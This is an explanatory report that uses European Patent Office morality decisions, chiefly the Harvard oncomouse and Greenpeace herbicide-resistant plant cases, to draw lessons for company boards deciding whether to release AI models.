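# What patent morality review teaches about ethical decisions on releasing AI models

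## What patent offices and AI release boards are asked to decide

A patent is a time-limited right to stop other people from making, using or selling an invention. Governments grant patents to reward inventors, who in return must publish how their inventions work. The usual conditions are technical. The invention must be new, not obvious to a specialist, and usable in some industry. Many patent laws also bar patents on inventions whose commercial use would be contrary to public order or morality. This rule, called the morality exclusion, requires an office staffed mainly by scientists, engineers and patent lawyers to answer an ethical question.

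Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar question. Once a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic has trained a new model, the program underlying a product such as a chatbot, somebody has to decide whether outsiders may use it. This report calls the person or committee inside the company who makes that decision, or advises on it, a release board. Its members have to weigh the harm a model could do against its usefulness, and many of them are technical staff. The comparison with patent offices is worth making because in both places technically trained people make an ethical judgement inside an institution built for another purpose, whether that is rewarding invention or developing and selling products. Patent offices have made these judgements for much longer, and they publish their reasons. There seems to be no literature comparing the two, so this report argues from the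 patent record, and the argument is only as strong as the resemblance between patent offices and release boards.

### From application to appeal

Much of the case law on morality comes from the European Patent Office (EPO) in Munich, which examines applications for 39 states. The EPO is separate from the European Union (EU), and its member states include Britain, Switzerland and Turkey. Its founding treaty dates from 1973, and the current text is the EPO's *European Patent Convention* (2025). A European patent lasts twenty years from filing.

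The core of a patent application is its claims, the numbered sentences that define what the patent covers. A claim may cover a chemical compound, a method of making it, or an animal that carries a particular gene. Judges and examiners use the description and drawings to interpret the claims. A claim's breadth can affect whether it raises moral objections. For instance, a claim to a method of choosing the sex of mammals' offspring would cover humans unless the applicant excluded them, and applicants can often meet an objection by adding such an exclusion.

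The EPO publishes an application eighteen months after filing, or sooner if the applicant asks. From then on, anyone may submit observations on whether the invention is patentable, without becoming a party to the case. An examining division of three technically qualified examiners decides the application, though one of them usually does the work leading up to the decision. If the division finds a fault, it must invite the applicant to reply and amend the application, as often as necessary. It must then grant the patent if the application meets the requirements of the Convention and refuse it if not. Examiners therefore have no general power to refuse an invention they dislike, and any refusal on moral grounds must fit the wording of the exclusion.

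For nine months after the grant, any person may file an opposition, which is a challenge to the patent before the EPO. The permitted grounds include the morality exclusion, so a campaign group can raise it as well as a commercial rival. At least two of the three examiners on the opposition division must have had no part in the grant. The division can reject the opposition, uphold the patent in an amended form or revoke it, and a revoked patent is treated as if it had never had any effect. Hearings before an examining division are closed and opposition hearings are normally public, so an outsider with a moral objection gets a public hearing only after the patent is granted.

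Any party that loses may appeal within two months, and the appeal suspends the decision. The case goes to a Board of Appeal, whose members serve five-year terms and take no instructions from the office. If a point of law is of fundamental importance, or if the law needs uniform application, the board can refer a question to the Enlarged Board of Appeal. The Convention fixes who sits at each stage:

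| Body | Usual members | Members in harder cases |
|---|---|---|
| Examining division | 3 technical | 3 technical, 1 legal |
| Opposition division | 3 technical | 3 technical, 1 legal |
| Board of Appeal | 2 technical, 1 legal | 3 technical, 2 legal |
| Enlarged Board, on points of law | 5 legal, 2 technical | the same |

Lawyers form a majority only on the Enlarged Board. The Convention does not require members at any level to have training in ethics, although the parties may submit expert opinions as evidence.

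The legal scholar McMahon (2023) argues in *Decision-Makers, Institutional Influences and the Role of Ethical issues in the Patenting* that the make-up of these panels affects the outcome. She reasons that people from technical fields where ethical issues seldom come up tend to keep treating those issues as marginal even when the law makes them relevant, and that the lawyers who join them mostly come from commercial patent practice. She describes the EPO's handling of moral questions as "light touch". She relies on theories of how institutions behave and a reading of past decisions, without a controlled comparison, so her argument makes the link between background and outcome plausible but does not measure it.

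The EPO's examiners and boards decide day to day what the morality exclusion means, but they do not always have the final word. National courts can revoke European patents after grant, and since June 2023 so can the Unified Patent Court, for the EU states that joined it. The EU's Court of Justice interprets EU patent legislation when another court sends it a question, though McMahon notes that such referrals are rare in this field.

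### The legal texts

Moral limits on patents long predate biotechnology, the field that made them controversial. Thambisetty (2002), in *Understanding Morality as a Ground for Exclusion From Patentability Under European Law*, traces them to the English Statute of Monopolies of 1623, which withheld protection from monopolies that were "generally inconvenient". Nineteenth-century writers took this phrase to cover inventions that offended public morals. English authorities rarely used it, and Thambisetty suggests this may be because inventors did not apply for patents on things that were so clearly unacceptable.

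Article 53(a) of the Convention, the modern European rule, forbids patents on inventions whose commercial exploitation would be contrary to "ordre public" or morality. Ordre public is French for public order, and in European patent law it covers public security, physical integrity and the environment. Until December 2007 the article also barred patents on inventions whose publication would be contrary to either, as an earlier version in the European Patent Office's *Exceptions to patentability* shows. As Thambisetty points out, the words "would be" make it irrelevant whether anyone is actually exploiting the invention. Examiners therefore have to assess hypothetical commercial use.

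Article 27(2) of the TRIPS agreement, the World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty on intellectual property, limits the moral exclusions that member states may adopt but does not require them to adopt any. A state may deny a patent if it needs to prevent commercial exploitation of the invention within its territory to protect ordre public or morality. This includes protecting human, animal or plant life or health and avoiding serious damage to the environment. The European rule is stricter because the office must refuse a patent if the invention falls within Article 53(a).

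For living matter there is a further text, the European Union's *Directive 98/44/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (1998), usually known as the Biotechnology Directive. Its negotiation took more than ten years. The European Parliament rejected an earlier version, and according to McMahon the law passed only after amendments that dealt with ethical concerns. Article 6(1) repeats the general exclusion in almost the same words as the Convention. Article 6(2) then names four things that nobody may patent:

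- processes for cloning human beings;
- methods of altering the human germ line, meaning genetic changes that a person's descendants would inherit;
- uses of human embryos for industrial or commercial purposes;
- genetic modification of animals that is likely to make them suffer and brings no substantial medical benefit to people or animals, together with the animals that result.

The legislators explained in the preamble that the list could not be exhaustive. They added to it processes for making chimeras (organisms with cells from two species) from human and animal germ cells or totipotent cells (cells that can grow into a complete organism). They also said that the embryo bar does not cover therapeutic or diagnostic inventions that are applied to an embryo and useful to it.

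EU law does not bind the European Patent Office (EPO), but the office adopted the Directive as a supplementary guide to its own Convention and copied the four bars into its Rule 28. According to the EPO's *List of exceptions (Rule 28)*, the bars give concrete form to the general ideas of ordre public and morality in biotechnology. So examiners check an invention against the four bars first and, if none applies, move on to the general exclusion, as described in *Article 53(a) EPC*, a chapter of the EPO's digest of case law.

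All three texts contain the proviso that exploitation is not immoral merely because the law prohibits it. The reason is easiest to see at the EPO, where a single decision serves 39 countries. Without the proviso, one country's ban on an act that is legal in others could count against a patent in all of them. Countries also introduce and repeal bans within the twenty-year life of a patent. The word "merely" means that a prohibition can still serve as evidence alongside other reasons. Thambisetty reads the proviso as recognizing that morality and law have different boundaries. The proviso is awkward for lawyers who define ordre public as a body of binding legal rules. Under their definition, the article would exclude inventions for breaking the law and, in the same sentence, deny that breaking the law is enough to exclude them.

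It is less clear whose morality counts. The preamble to the Directive links ordre public and morality to the ethical principles recognised in a member state, and the Court of Justice has accepted that states have some discretion in applying the general exclusion. An examining division in Munich doesn't have that discretion, because it must reach a single answer on a single text of the application.

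### How examiners apply the exclusion

Examiners at the European Patent Office (EPO) follow its Guidelines for Examination. The section *Matter contrary to "ordre public" or morality* contains what lawyers call the abhorrence test. Examiners ask whether the general public would probably find the invention "so abhorrent" that nobody could imagine an office granting a patent on it. They object if the answer is plainly yes, and not otherwise. The current edition of the Guidelines took effect on 1 April 2026, and the EPO's list of sections amended for that edition does not include the morality passage (European Patent Office, 2026).

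Each part of this formula favours the applicant. The general public must find the invention abhorrent, so a minority's disgust is not enough. Granting a patent must also be unthinkable, not merely unwise or distasteful. Examiners object only where the answer is clear, so doubtful cases go through. The Guidelines say the exclusion is likely to come up only in "rare and extreme cases" and give anti-personnel mines as an obvious example. In another example, breeders may legitimately avoid farm animal offspring of an unwanted sex or colour, but the same selection in human beings would be contrary to ordre public or morality.

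Under the Guidelines, the possibility that someone could abuse an invention is not enough to refuse it a patent, provided that people can also exploit it in an acceptable way. Many inventions have some harmful use, and this rule exempts nearly all of them from the exclusion. The landmine is still excluded because it is hard to name a use for it other than maiming people.

Thambisetty calls this a high-threshold, permissive approach and contrasts it with a precautionary one, under which an office would refuse a patent at the slightest moral doubt. Article 53(a) does not specify which approach to take. "Contrary to morality" could describe anything from the mildly improper to the monstrous, and the EPO chose to apply the phrase only to the monstrous.

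Examiners also use standards other than abhorrence. Under a balancing test, they weigh an invention's harms and risks against its usefulness and refuse the patent if the harms are greater. The EPO first did this for a mouse engineered to develop cancer, weighing the animal's suffering against the medical benefit. A categorical bar is a listed prohibition that applies whatever the benefits. For example, the bar on cloning human beings would apply even if the invention could cure a disease. The Directive's rule on suffering animals combines the two standards, because it is a listed prohibition that requires examiners to consider how much medical benefit there is.

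The standard determines what examiners need to know. Under an abhorrence standard, they need to estimate public feeling. Under a balancing standard, they need facts about harms and benefits, many of which have not yet occurred when the application arrives. Under a categorical bar, they mainly need to define what is barred, for example by deciding what counts as an embryo.

### A patent is not a permission

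When a patent office refuses a patent, it withholds a right to exclude others. Under Article 28 of TRIPS, the owner of a patent on a product may prevent others from making, using, selling or importing it without consent, but the article does not entitle the owner to do any of these things. A company with a patent on a new drug still needs a medicines regulator's approval before selling it. The European Patent Convention reflects this requirement by letting states extend the patent term for products that need such approval. The preamble to the European Union's Directive also states that a patent does not authorise its holder to carry out the invention, and that patent law cannot replace laws on safety, the environment, animal welfare or research.

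Refusing a patent therefore does not ban the invention. If the invention was legal before, it remains legal, and anyone may now use it without paying for a licence. The owner of the cancer-mouse patent argued in its defence that revocation might for this reason lead to more such mice. Others have concluded more broadly that granting a patent is morally neutral and that ethical control belongs to the regulators who govern use.

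Thambisetty disputes this. She argues that a patent keeps competitors from exploiting the invention, and that its holder can license it, sell it or show it to investors. The grant also gives the invention some legitimacy, she adds, and regulators may hesitate to restrict something the state has already rewarded. She concedes that a determined profiteer will ignore the patent office's disapproval, but thinks it may deter a more conventional inventor. She offers no figures for that effect, which probably varies a good deal with how much an industry depends on patents. Her argument from the text of Article 53(a) is stronger. The article makes the grant of a patent depend on the morality of exploiting the invention, so it would have no purpose if grant and exploitation were unrelated.

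The TRIPS agreement lets a state exclude an invention from patenting on moral grounds only where the state needs to prevent its commercial exploitation. *Human Embryos, Patents and Global Trade* (Porter, 2010) considers whether a WTO member may refuse such a patent while leaving the product on sale. On a strict reading of the treaty, a country that tolerates the sale would struggle to show that it needed to prevent it.

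A release board has more direct power than a patent office. As long as only the company holds the model, the board's refusal keeps that model out of public use, although it does not stop a competitor from building and releasing a similar one.

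## The Harvard oncomouse: weighing animal suffering against medical benefit

Philip Leder of Harvard University and Timothy Stewart created the cancer-prone mouse that led the European Patent Office (EPO) to adopt a balancing test. They injected an oncogene, a gene that can cause tumours, into a fertilised mouse egg, so that the resulting mouse carried the gene in all its cells and passed it on to its young. Researchers could use these "oncomice" to test whether a chemical causes cancer or protects against it. According to Leder, such tests on ordinary laboratory animals were expensive because scientists had to give them large doses of a suspect chemical and then monitor them for a long time.

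Harvard applied for a European patent on 24 June 1985. Its worked examples were all mice, but it claimed every non-human animal engineered to carry a cancer-causing gene. Much of the nineteen-year dispute that followed was about whether the patent should cover animals other than mice.

### From refusal to grant

The European Patent Office's *Decision of the Examining Division dated 14 July 1989* (1989) refused the application on two grounds, neither of them moral. The European Patent Convention separately bars patents on animal varieties, and the examiners read this as a bar on patenting any animal. Harvard's claims also still covered all non-human mammals, and the examiners doubted that a technique that worked in mice would work in apes or elephants.

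The examiners did discuss morality with Harvard at the hearing. They asked whether researchers could study cancer without animals, and noted that the purpose of the invention was to produce tumours. They also raised the treatment of animals as objects, the danger that escaped mice would spread the gene by mating, and the disruption of evolution. The EPO's Guidelines gave them little help, because at that time they described Article 53(a), the morality exclusion, as a rule against inventions likely to lead to riot, crime or generally offensive behaviour, with a letter bomb as the example. The examiners observed that the mouse might benefit mankind and concluded that patent law was "not the right legislative tool" for the dangers they had listed. They therefore left Article 53(a) out of their reasons for refusal.

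Harvard appealed, and the European Patent Office's Board of Appeal overturned the refusal in October 1990 in *Onco-mouse/HARVARD* (T 19/90). The board held that the Convention excludes certain categories of animals but not animals as such. It also held that examiners may object to a broad claim as insufficiently explained only if they have serious doubts supported by verifiable facts. It told the examiners that they had to consider morality under Article 53(a), because putting an oncogene into animals gave "compelling reasons" to do so. The answer would depend mainly on "a careful weighing up" of the animals' suffering and possible risks to the environment against the invention's usefulness to mankind.

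This formula specifies what to weigh on each side, but not how much usefulness would justify a given amount of suffering. The board left that judgement to the examining division, which had earlier called patent law unsuitable for making it.

### How examiners weighed the mouse in 1992

The examining division granted the patent, which covered all non-human mammals, on 3 April 1992. Examiners do not normally explain a decision to grant, but this case had attracted so much attention that they published their reasons in the European Patent Office's *Grant of European patent No. 0 169 672 (Onco-mouse/Harvard)* (1992). They identified three interests: curing dangerous diseases, protecting the environment from the uncontrolled spread of unwanted genes, and avoiding cruelty to animals. They wrote that a threat to the environment or cruelty to animals could make an invention immoral unless the benefit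 to mankind was greater.

The examiners first considered the benefit. They reasoned that cancer is one of the most common causes of death, so any contribution to better treatments was "valuable and highly welcome by everybody". Their reasoning was about the importance of cancer; they cited no experiment with the mouse and did not estimate how much it would contribute to treatment.

The examiners next considered animal suffering. They relied on the applicant, Harvard, which had pointed out that researchers would need fewer oncomice than ordinary animals for the same tests. The examiners concluded that the invention would reduce animal suffering overall, and they counted this as a benefit. They gave no figures for how many fewer animals would be used or how much an oncomouse suffers. Their conclusion also assumes that researchers would run about as many tests as before, but a quicker and cheaper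 test might lead them to run more.

The examiners then asked whether there was an alternative to animal testing that was equally reliable and accepted by health authorities. As evidence of scientific opinion, they cited one review article, published by A. Berns in *Current Biology* in 1991, which concluded that oncomice were a powerful tool for identifying genes that act together to produce tumours. The examiners took this as clear evidence that scientists considered animal tests "indispensable" in cancer research. But Berns's conclusion, as they reported it, shows only that oncomice were useful. The examiners would have needed a comparison with alternatives, such as cell cultures, to show that animal tests were indispensable.

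On environmental risk, the examiners considered only the intended use, in which qualified staff would keep the mice in laboratories under controlled conditions. They reasoned that a release would take deliberate misuse or "blatant ignorance", and did not think the possibility of such behaviour should decide whether to grant a patent. They also left the handling of dangerous material to specialised government authorities. On this point they kept the 1989 view that patent law was the wrong tool, even though the board had told them to consider environmental risk.

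The examiners granted the patent because they found that the mouse was a useful test animal, would reduce animal testing and posed a low risk. They added that other transgenic animals, meaning animals with an inserted gene, might lead to a different result. All the findings favoured Harvard, and the procedure partly explains why. Many members of the public had sent the EPO objections during the appeal, but Harvard was the only party to the case. Nobody with a formal role had a reason to test Harvard's claims about the benefits.

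### Seventeen oppositions

That changed after the grant, when seventeen oppositions arrived between December 1992 and February 1993. The European Patent Office's *Decision of the opposition division dated 7 November 2001* (2003) lists the opponents, none of which was a commercial rival. They included animal welfare societies from Britain, Germany and Austria, Green parliamentary groups, a Protestant church association in Cologne, the German state of Hesse, and more than a thousand individuals who filed jointly.

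Some critics did not want patent examiners to settle the ethics of the oncomouse. In *This mouse should roar*, an article for the British newspaper *The Independent*, Wilkie (1993) reported technical arguments that the EPO had overvalued the mouse's usefulness to research. He added that the question was not narrowly technical and that "the technocrats of the EPO" should not decide it. He also quoted David Owen of Britain's Medical Research Council, who was giving his personal view. Owen feared that linking morality to patents would lead to irrational patent decisions and bad ethical ones, and he wanted a separate mechanism to regulate how people exploit inventions.

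The opposition division held a four-day hearing in November 1995 and a second in November 2001. In 1999, the EPO adopted the European Union's rule against genetic modification that makes animals suffer without substantial medical benefit. The division took the laws common to most European countries as the best indicator of what Europeans consider right or wrong. Those laws allowed experiments on animals under certain conditions, so the division held that patents on test animals were acceptable in principle.

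The division asked whether the inventor had "bona fide reasons" at the filing date to expect a medical benefit. This standard is easy to meet, since an inventor will naturally say that the invention has value, as the British Union for the Abolition of Vivisection, one of the opponents, argued on appeal. The division found that Harvard met the standard because it had made the animals for a good cause, progress in cancer research.

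The division did find the claims too broad, since many mammals are not test animals. Harvard offered to add the words "said animal being for experimental or testing purposes". The division rejected this because a product claim normally covers the product even when it is used for something other than the stated purpose. It accepted another of Harvard's proposals, which limited the patent to rodents. Some rodents are not test animals either, but the division tolerated that.

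In her doctoral thesis on the case, *The fundamental importance of morality to the patenting of animals*, Richards (2002) criticised the effectiveness of these hearings and the assessment of the moral objections. She proposed changes to the EPO's structure so that it could treat morality with proper care.

### Two tests in the 2004 appeal

Six opponents appealed, and the European Patent Office's Board of Appeal decided the case on 6 July 2004 (*Transgenic animals/HARVARD*, T 315/03). A twenty-year term counted from Harvard's filing would have ended in June 2005, less than a year later. So for nearly the whole term, nobody could be sure which animals the patent would finally cover.

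The board separated two tests that the opposition division had merged. The first is the narrow rule taken from EU law, then Rule 23d(d) and now Rule 28(d). If the animals are likely to suffer even slightly, the patent can stand only if a substantial medical benefit is also likely. The board added that the benefit must come from the same animals that suffer. Its example was a claim covering cats and lions, where both would suffer but only research on cats was likely to yield a medical benefit. Without this requirement, an applicant could use the benefit from cats to justify the suffering of lions.

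An invention that passes the narrow rule then faces the wider test from T 19/90. The two differ as follows:

| | Narrow rule | Wider test |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Any likely animal suffering | Animal suffering, including its degree, and environmental risk |
| Benefit | Likely and substantial medical benefit | Usefulness to mankind of any kind |
| Non-animal alternatives | Irrelevant | Relevant |
| Other moral arguments | Irrelevant | Relevant if evidence supports them |

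Under both tests the board assessed the case as of the filing date or, as here, the date of an earlier application whose priority the applicant claims. If it used the date of the final decision instead, parties would have an incentive to delay in the hope of better evidence. Later evidence could still count if it showed what was likely at the earlier date. The application itself had to make the medical benefit plausible, and an inventor's sincere belief was not enough. Both sides could then file evidence to support or challenge the claimed benefit.

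### Why rodents failed and mice passed

A patent owner may propose a preferred set of claims and narrower fallbacks. Harvard's preferred set covered all rodents, and its first fallback covered only mice.

The claim to rodents failed the narrow rule. Nobody disputed that the animals would suffer, since the invention was meant to make them more likely to develop tumours, and the claim covered even squirrels, beavers and porcupines. But the board found no evidence of a likely medical benefit from any rodent except mice. Harvard argued that different rodents would give researchers a range of models for studying cancer. The board called this "purely hypothetical", because Harvard had filed no evidence that each kind of rodent would contribute something. The patent therefore could not cover even rats, which are common laboratory animals. The board said that the rodent claim would have failed the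 wider test too.

With mice, suffering was again certain, but the board now had evidence of benefit. It could infer a likely benefit from the patent's purpose, which was to further cancer research. Harvard had also supplied expert declarations and published papers. Because all mice of the genus *Mus* are closely related, the board found it credible that results from the mice in the examples would extend to the others. The suffering and the benefit therefore matched, and the claim passed the narrow rule.

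The wider test should have been harder to pass, because it lets the board ask how much the animals suffer. In its general discussion, the board said it could take the degree of suffering into account. When it came to the mice, it noted that nobody had produced evidence of this and declared that measuring suffering would be "not only distasteful but effectively impossible". It said any suffering was enough to require a balancing benefit. But if mild discomfort and a slow death from cancer count equally, the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the patent owner can show a benefit. Suffering is hard to measure, but animal researchers already had to make rougher judgements of this kind. One opponent pointed out that a 1986 European directive required them to keep suffering to a minimum.

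The board considered whether there were alternatives to using animals, and this counted in Harvard's favour. The opponents proposed cell cultures but filed no evidence that these would be as good, while Harvard replied that only a whole animal has an immune system to study. Mathys & Squire (2021), a firm of patent attorneys, noted that the existence of alternative compounds was a key reason for refusal in a later case about a drug. The board gave little weight to the danger of the mice escaping, citing an earlier decision on herbicide-resistant plants in which opponents had failed to prove an environmental threat.

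The opponents also relied on opinion polls, including a 1996 EU survey of 16,000 people. It asked whether it was morally acceptable to develop genetically modified animals for laboratory research, "such as a mouse that has genes which cause it to develop cancer". According to the opponent that cited it, 47.8% found this unacceptable and 41.2% acceptable. The board objected that the question mixed a general issue with a particular one, and that the share of people with no recorded view was larger than the gap between the two sides. These criticisms are fair, but the result hardly shows public approval either. The board inferred acceptance mainly from the laws that permit and control animal research. It found that Europeans respected animals as sentient beings and also accepted their use in testing medicines. It said there was public "unease" about patents involving animals, but no evidence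 of moral disapproval of using mice in cancer research.

So the patent survived for mice, and Harvard had little reason to complain. The claims had narrowed from all animals to mammals, then rodents and finally mice, but the patent's examples used only mice. The Scientist's *EPO restricts OncoMouse patent* reported that Leder praised the decision and that the patent still protected any oncomouse, however it was made.

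The EPO could narrow the patent rather than grant it in full or refuse it. Removing only the animals for which nobody had shown a benefit was more precise than rejecting the invention because its owner had asked for too much. But narrowing did not protect the excluded animals, such as squirrels, because nobody needed a patent to make them cancer-prone.

### The same weighing in 2012

A Board of Appeal used both tests again in *T 1262/04* (2012), which concerned a method of watching tumours inside living mice. Researchers give a mouse tumour cells that produce light, and a detector picks up the light through the animal's body, so they can see whether a treatment slows the cancer without killing the mouse. Some of the claims covered mice whose own genes were unaltered. *Case 6*, an account by Mewburn Ellis, the firm that represented the applicant, says that the firm's lawyer argued that the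 narrow rule was irrelevant to these claims. The board agreed that the rule did not apply to them directly. It saw no need to decide whether to extend the rule by analogy, because the method passed both tests.

The applicant again supplied the evidence of benefit, in declarations by three professors. One said that the imaging could greatly speed up medical research, including the search for drugs. Another said that it had already had a significant impact on drug discovery. The third drew the conclusion of the balancing test himself, saying that the potential medical benefits "far outweigh" any distress to the animals.

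The board also gave weight to the applicant's "credible assertion" that researchers would need fewer animals. The reasoning was better than in 1992, because the declarations explained how. In most drug studies researchers had to kill one or more animals at each time point, but with imaging they could follow the same animals throughout. That supports a reduction per study, but not a reduction in the total number of animals used. The applicant had already limited its claims to mice, so the board did not have to consider any animal for which the balance might have been different.

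### Did the medical benefit arrive?

Critics of the oncomouse patent say the EPO turned out to be wrong. Testbiotech (2017), a German organisation that campaigns against patents on animals, wrote that the mouse "never played a role in developing pharmaceuticals or therapies". It added that the promised fall in animal numbers had not happened. It reported that researchers in Germany alone used more than a million genetically engineered animals in 2015, and that the annual number had nearly tripled between 2004 and 2013.

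The evidence on the other side comes from the file in T 315/03, and Harvard supplied it. Leder's declaration had four scientific papers attached, which the European Patent Office summarised in its decision:

- In 1995 researchers reported that oncomice were a useful model for screening substances that make breast tumours visible in scans.
- A 1996 study used them to examine how alcohol and cocaine promote tumours.
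- In 2001 one team delayed tumour growth, and made some tumours shrink, with a combination of two treatments.
- Also in 2001, another team successfully vaccinated oncomice against breast tumours.

These papers show that scientists used oncomice in cancer research, including early tests of possible treatments, but not that any patient ever received a treatment that came from the mouse. The board nevertheless described them as evidence of "actual medical benefits", so in practice it counted progress in research as medical benefit. Four papers chosen by the patent owner are also a poor guide to how much the mouse mattered to the field.

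Testbiotech's charge is no better supported. Testbiotech cites no study of how drug developers used the mouse, and "never" is a strong claim about a research tool, whose contribution to a drug may be indirect and hard to trace. In the 2004 appeal, the anti-vivisection group argued more cautiously that the benefits had been "only modest" after nearly two decades. The four papers are consistent with that, as is Harvard's own remark to the board that the invention had been "remarkably unprofitable", although a research tool can earn little and still be useful.

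The German figures do not settle the question of animal numbers, because they cover all genetically engineered animals, not just oncomice, and the number used can rise while each experiment needs fewer. They do show the weak step in the 1992 reasoning, since using fewer animals per test does not guarantee a lower total. Even solid proof that the mouse had led to no treatment would not by itself have defeated the patent, because the board asked what was likely in June 1984. Checking whether the prediction came true would require tracing approved treatments back to experiments on oncomice, which neither the EPO nor the parties attempted.

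## Herbicide-resistant plants: how much proof of harm an office demands

In the oncomouse case, everyone agreed that the mice would suffer. Genetically engineered crops were a harder problem for the European Patent Office (EPO) because opponents feared environmental damage that might never happen. The EPO had to decide how much proof of such damage it needed before refusing or revoking a patent.

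In October 1990 the EPO granted Plant Genetic Systems and its co-owners a patent on plants that survive weedkiller. The inventors had inserted a foreign gene into plant cells, which then made a protein that neutralises one class of herbicides, the glutamine synthetase inhibitors. A farmer can spray a field of such plants and kill only the weeds. The worked examples included tobacco, potatoes and tomatoes. The 44 claims covered plant cells, seeds, whole plants, and methods of protecting crops against weeds and fungal diseases.

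### Greenpeace's challenge

The environmental group Greenpeace opposed the patent, and the opposition division rejected its case in December 1992. The division said that an opposition was not the proper place to debate the pros and cons of plant genetic engineering. It applied the abhorrence test, found that the invention was not abhorrent, and declined to weigh risks against benefits. It held that nobody could accurately determine the extent of the risks, and that perceptions of them might change during the life of the patent.

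Greenpeace appealed. A Board of Appeal decided the case, T 356/93, and gave its reasons in the European Patent Office's *Decision of Technical Board of Appeal 3.3.4 dated 21 February 1995* (1995).

Greenpeace argued that plant genetic resources were the heritage of mankind, and it objected to the technology as a form of dominion over nature. But it mainly argued that the engineered crops could become weeds, that the resistance gene could spread to other plants, and that ecosystems could suffer irreversible damage. It also said that farmers would use more herbicide. If the board applied the balancing test from the oncomouse case, Greenpeace argued, it would find no indisputable benefit to weigh against these dangers. Greenpeace conceded, however, that the EPO could not assume unproven risks, so its case depended on the documents it had filed.

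The patent's owners replied that Greenpeace had no positive evidence of harm and that other institutions were better qualified to assess it.

### Definitions of morality and ordre public

The drafters of the European Patent Convention found no common European definition of morality and left European institutions to define it. The board defined morality as the belief that some behaviour is right and other behaviour wrong, based on all the accepted norms "deeply rooted in a particular culture". The relevant culture is that of European society and civilisation, so an invention offends morality if exploiting it would break that culture's conventionally accepted standards of conduct.

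The board read ordre public as excluding inventions whose exploitation is likely to breach public peace or social order, for example through terrorism, or to "seriously prejudice the environment". Under the Convention, an invention is not excluded merely because national law bans its exploitation, and the board added that legal permission does not by itself make exploitation acceptable.

These definitions do not mention abhorrence. Taken literally, they make immorality easier to show, since conduct can fall short of accepted standards without horrifying anyone. The difference did not affect the outcome here. The board reasoned that traditional breeders also introduce new genetic material to improve plants and could produce the same herbicide resistance by selection. In its view, only a misuse or destructive use of genetic engineering would be immoral, and growing herbicide-resistant crops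 was neither.

### Why the board discounted opinion surveys

Greenpeace relied on two surveys. In one, 82% of Swedish farmers were against genetic engineering, and particularly against "super crops" such as herbicide-resistant plants. In the other, 69% of Swiss respondents opposed patents on animals and plants. The board gave several reasons for not treating such results as decisive:

- People's answers do not necessarily reflect deeply rooted norms.
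- Results can change quickly, and the choice of questions and sample can influence them.
- A particular group, such as farmers, tends to express its own interests or biases.
- A useful survey would have to ask about the specific invention, and it is scarcely feasible to commission one for each case.
- Even a majority in every member state would not be enough to make an invention immoral.

The Swiss poll was about patents on living things, but Article 53(a) is about exploitation, and someone may dislike such patents without minding if farmers grow the plants. The Swedish survey was more relevant. The board's suspicion of farmers is also less convincing than it first appears, because farmers are the likely customers for such seed. Its refusal to follow majorities fits its definition of morality, which relies on deeply rooted norms rather than current opinion. But that leaves open what evidence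 would establish such a norm. The board cited no evidence of one for its own finding that the plants were acceptable, and relied on the analogy with breeding.

In the 2004 oncomouse decision, the board endorsed this scepticism (European Patent Office, 2006). It reasonably wanted to know, for instance, whether interviewers had stopped people on street corners or given them time to think, and what else they had asked. The board was less fair to a 1993 poll in which 70% of 500 Germans called patents on animals engineered for cancer research morally reprehensible. It said the poll established only that 350 people disapproved. If the pollsters had drawn their sample at random, the margin of error would have been about four percentage points, and the poll would have been good evidence of German opinion at the time. The better objection was again that the poll asked about patents.

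Under the EPO's Guidelines, examiners should consider how the general public would regard an invention. Oddly, the boards have made it very hard to prove what the public thinks by asking people.

### The board's argument on risk

The board treated environmental damage as a matter of ordre public and reasoned as follows:

1. The EPO may revoke a patent on environmental grounds only if someone has "sufficiently substantiated" the threat by the time it decides. This follows from the principle that exceptions to patentability are narrow.
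2. In most cases nobody can foresee the risks from the patent document alone. The EPO generally grants drug patents on laboratory or animal data, before any results from patients exist. Herbicides and insecticides are similar.
3. Regulators have the expertise and the test results to assess hazards realistically. Most countries that develop transgenic plants require approval even for small field trials. If regulators prohibit the invention, its owner cannot exploit it anyway. If they find little or no risk, patent protection should be available.
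4. Regulation may have gaps, but a gap does not give the EPO authority to do a regulator's job.
5. Weighing harms against benefits is one possible method, perhaps useful where there is actual damage, such as the suffering of the oncomice. Without sufficient evidence of actual disadvantages, the EPO has nothing to weigh.

Greenpeace's documents did not meet this standard. P. R. Beaumont, its main expert, warned in a 1991 report that weeds might acquire resistance, but added that "no reports have yet been received of resistance occurring". Another paper discussed how a crop might become a weed, but only in theory. A third described the risk of ecological damage as small but the possible damage as large. Several of the authors wanted regulators to assess such organisms carefully, which supported the board's argument more than Greenpeace's. The board accepted the documents as evidence of possible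 hazards, but did not accept that they led to a "definite conclusion" of serious harm.

Greenpeace did succeed in narrowing the patent, but on a ground unrelated to morality. The Convention separately bars patents on plant varieties, and the board held that the claims to whole plants and seeds included varieties. The owners kept 38 claims, including claims to the plant cells and the process for making the plants. They also kept some control over the plants themselves, because a patent on a process covers its direct products. The Enlarged Board later allowed broad claims that happen to include varieties.

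### Who carries the uncertainty

The decision does not make clear how strong the proof must be. At different points the board asked whether serious damage was "likely", whether the threat was "sufficiently substantiated", and whether the evidence was "conclusive". A harm can be likely long before anyone has conclusive proof of it. Greenpeace's papers described only possible harms and would probably have failed even the lowest of these standards, but the choice of standard would matter in a closer case.

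A test of likelihood also deals badly with damage that is improbable but would be very large. One of Greenpeace's papers suggested that the damage could be of this kind. Someone weighing risks would consider its size, but the board's approach leaves such damage out of the weighing because it is not likely enough.

Timing makes the objector's task even harder. The period for opposing a patent is short, and the board observed that exploitation is often just beginning while the EPO is dealing with a case. Beaumont reported no resistant weeds partly because they had had so little opportunity to appear. The rule from the 2004 oncomouse appeal is another obstacle. It ties the assessment to the filing or priority date, but environmental damage may appear only years later.

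The best defence of the board is that a mistaken grant need not cause any harm. A patent does not give a company permission to plant the crop. The company must still satisfy a regulator, which has far more data, so the EPO can presume in the inventor's favour. This argument is strong for a medicine, which doctors cannot prescribe until a regulator has reviewed trials in patients. It is weaker where the regulator is missing or ineffective, and whether AI companies face a comparable regulator is a separate question. The board's answer about gaps in regulation settles who has legal authority, but it may leave nobody dealing with the risk.

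Commentators disagree about whether the board meant to leave judging an invention's risks entirely to regulators. Derclaye (2009), in *Patent law's role in the protection of the environment*, argues that it did not. She points out that Article 53(a) still obliges the EPO to refuse a patent if the evidence before it shows serious environmental damage, so its role overlaps slightly with the regulators'. Her reading is the better one, since the board did examine Greenpeace's documents. In practice, though, an objector who could satisfy the board could presumably also persuade a regulator to ban the product, which leaves the patent office little to do.

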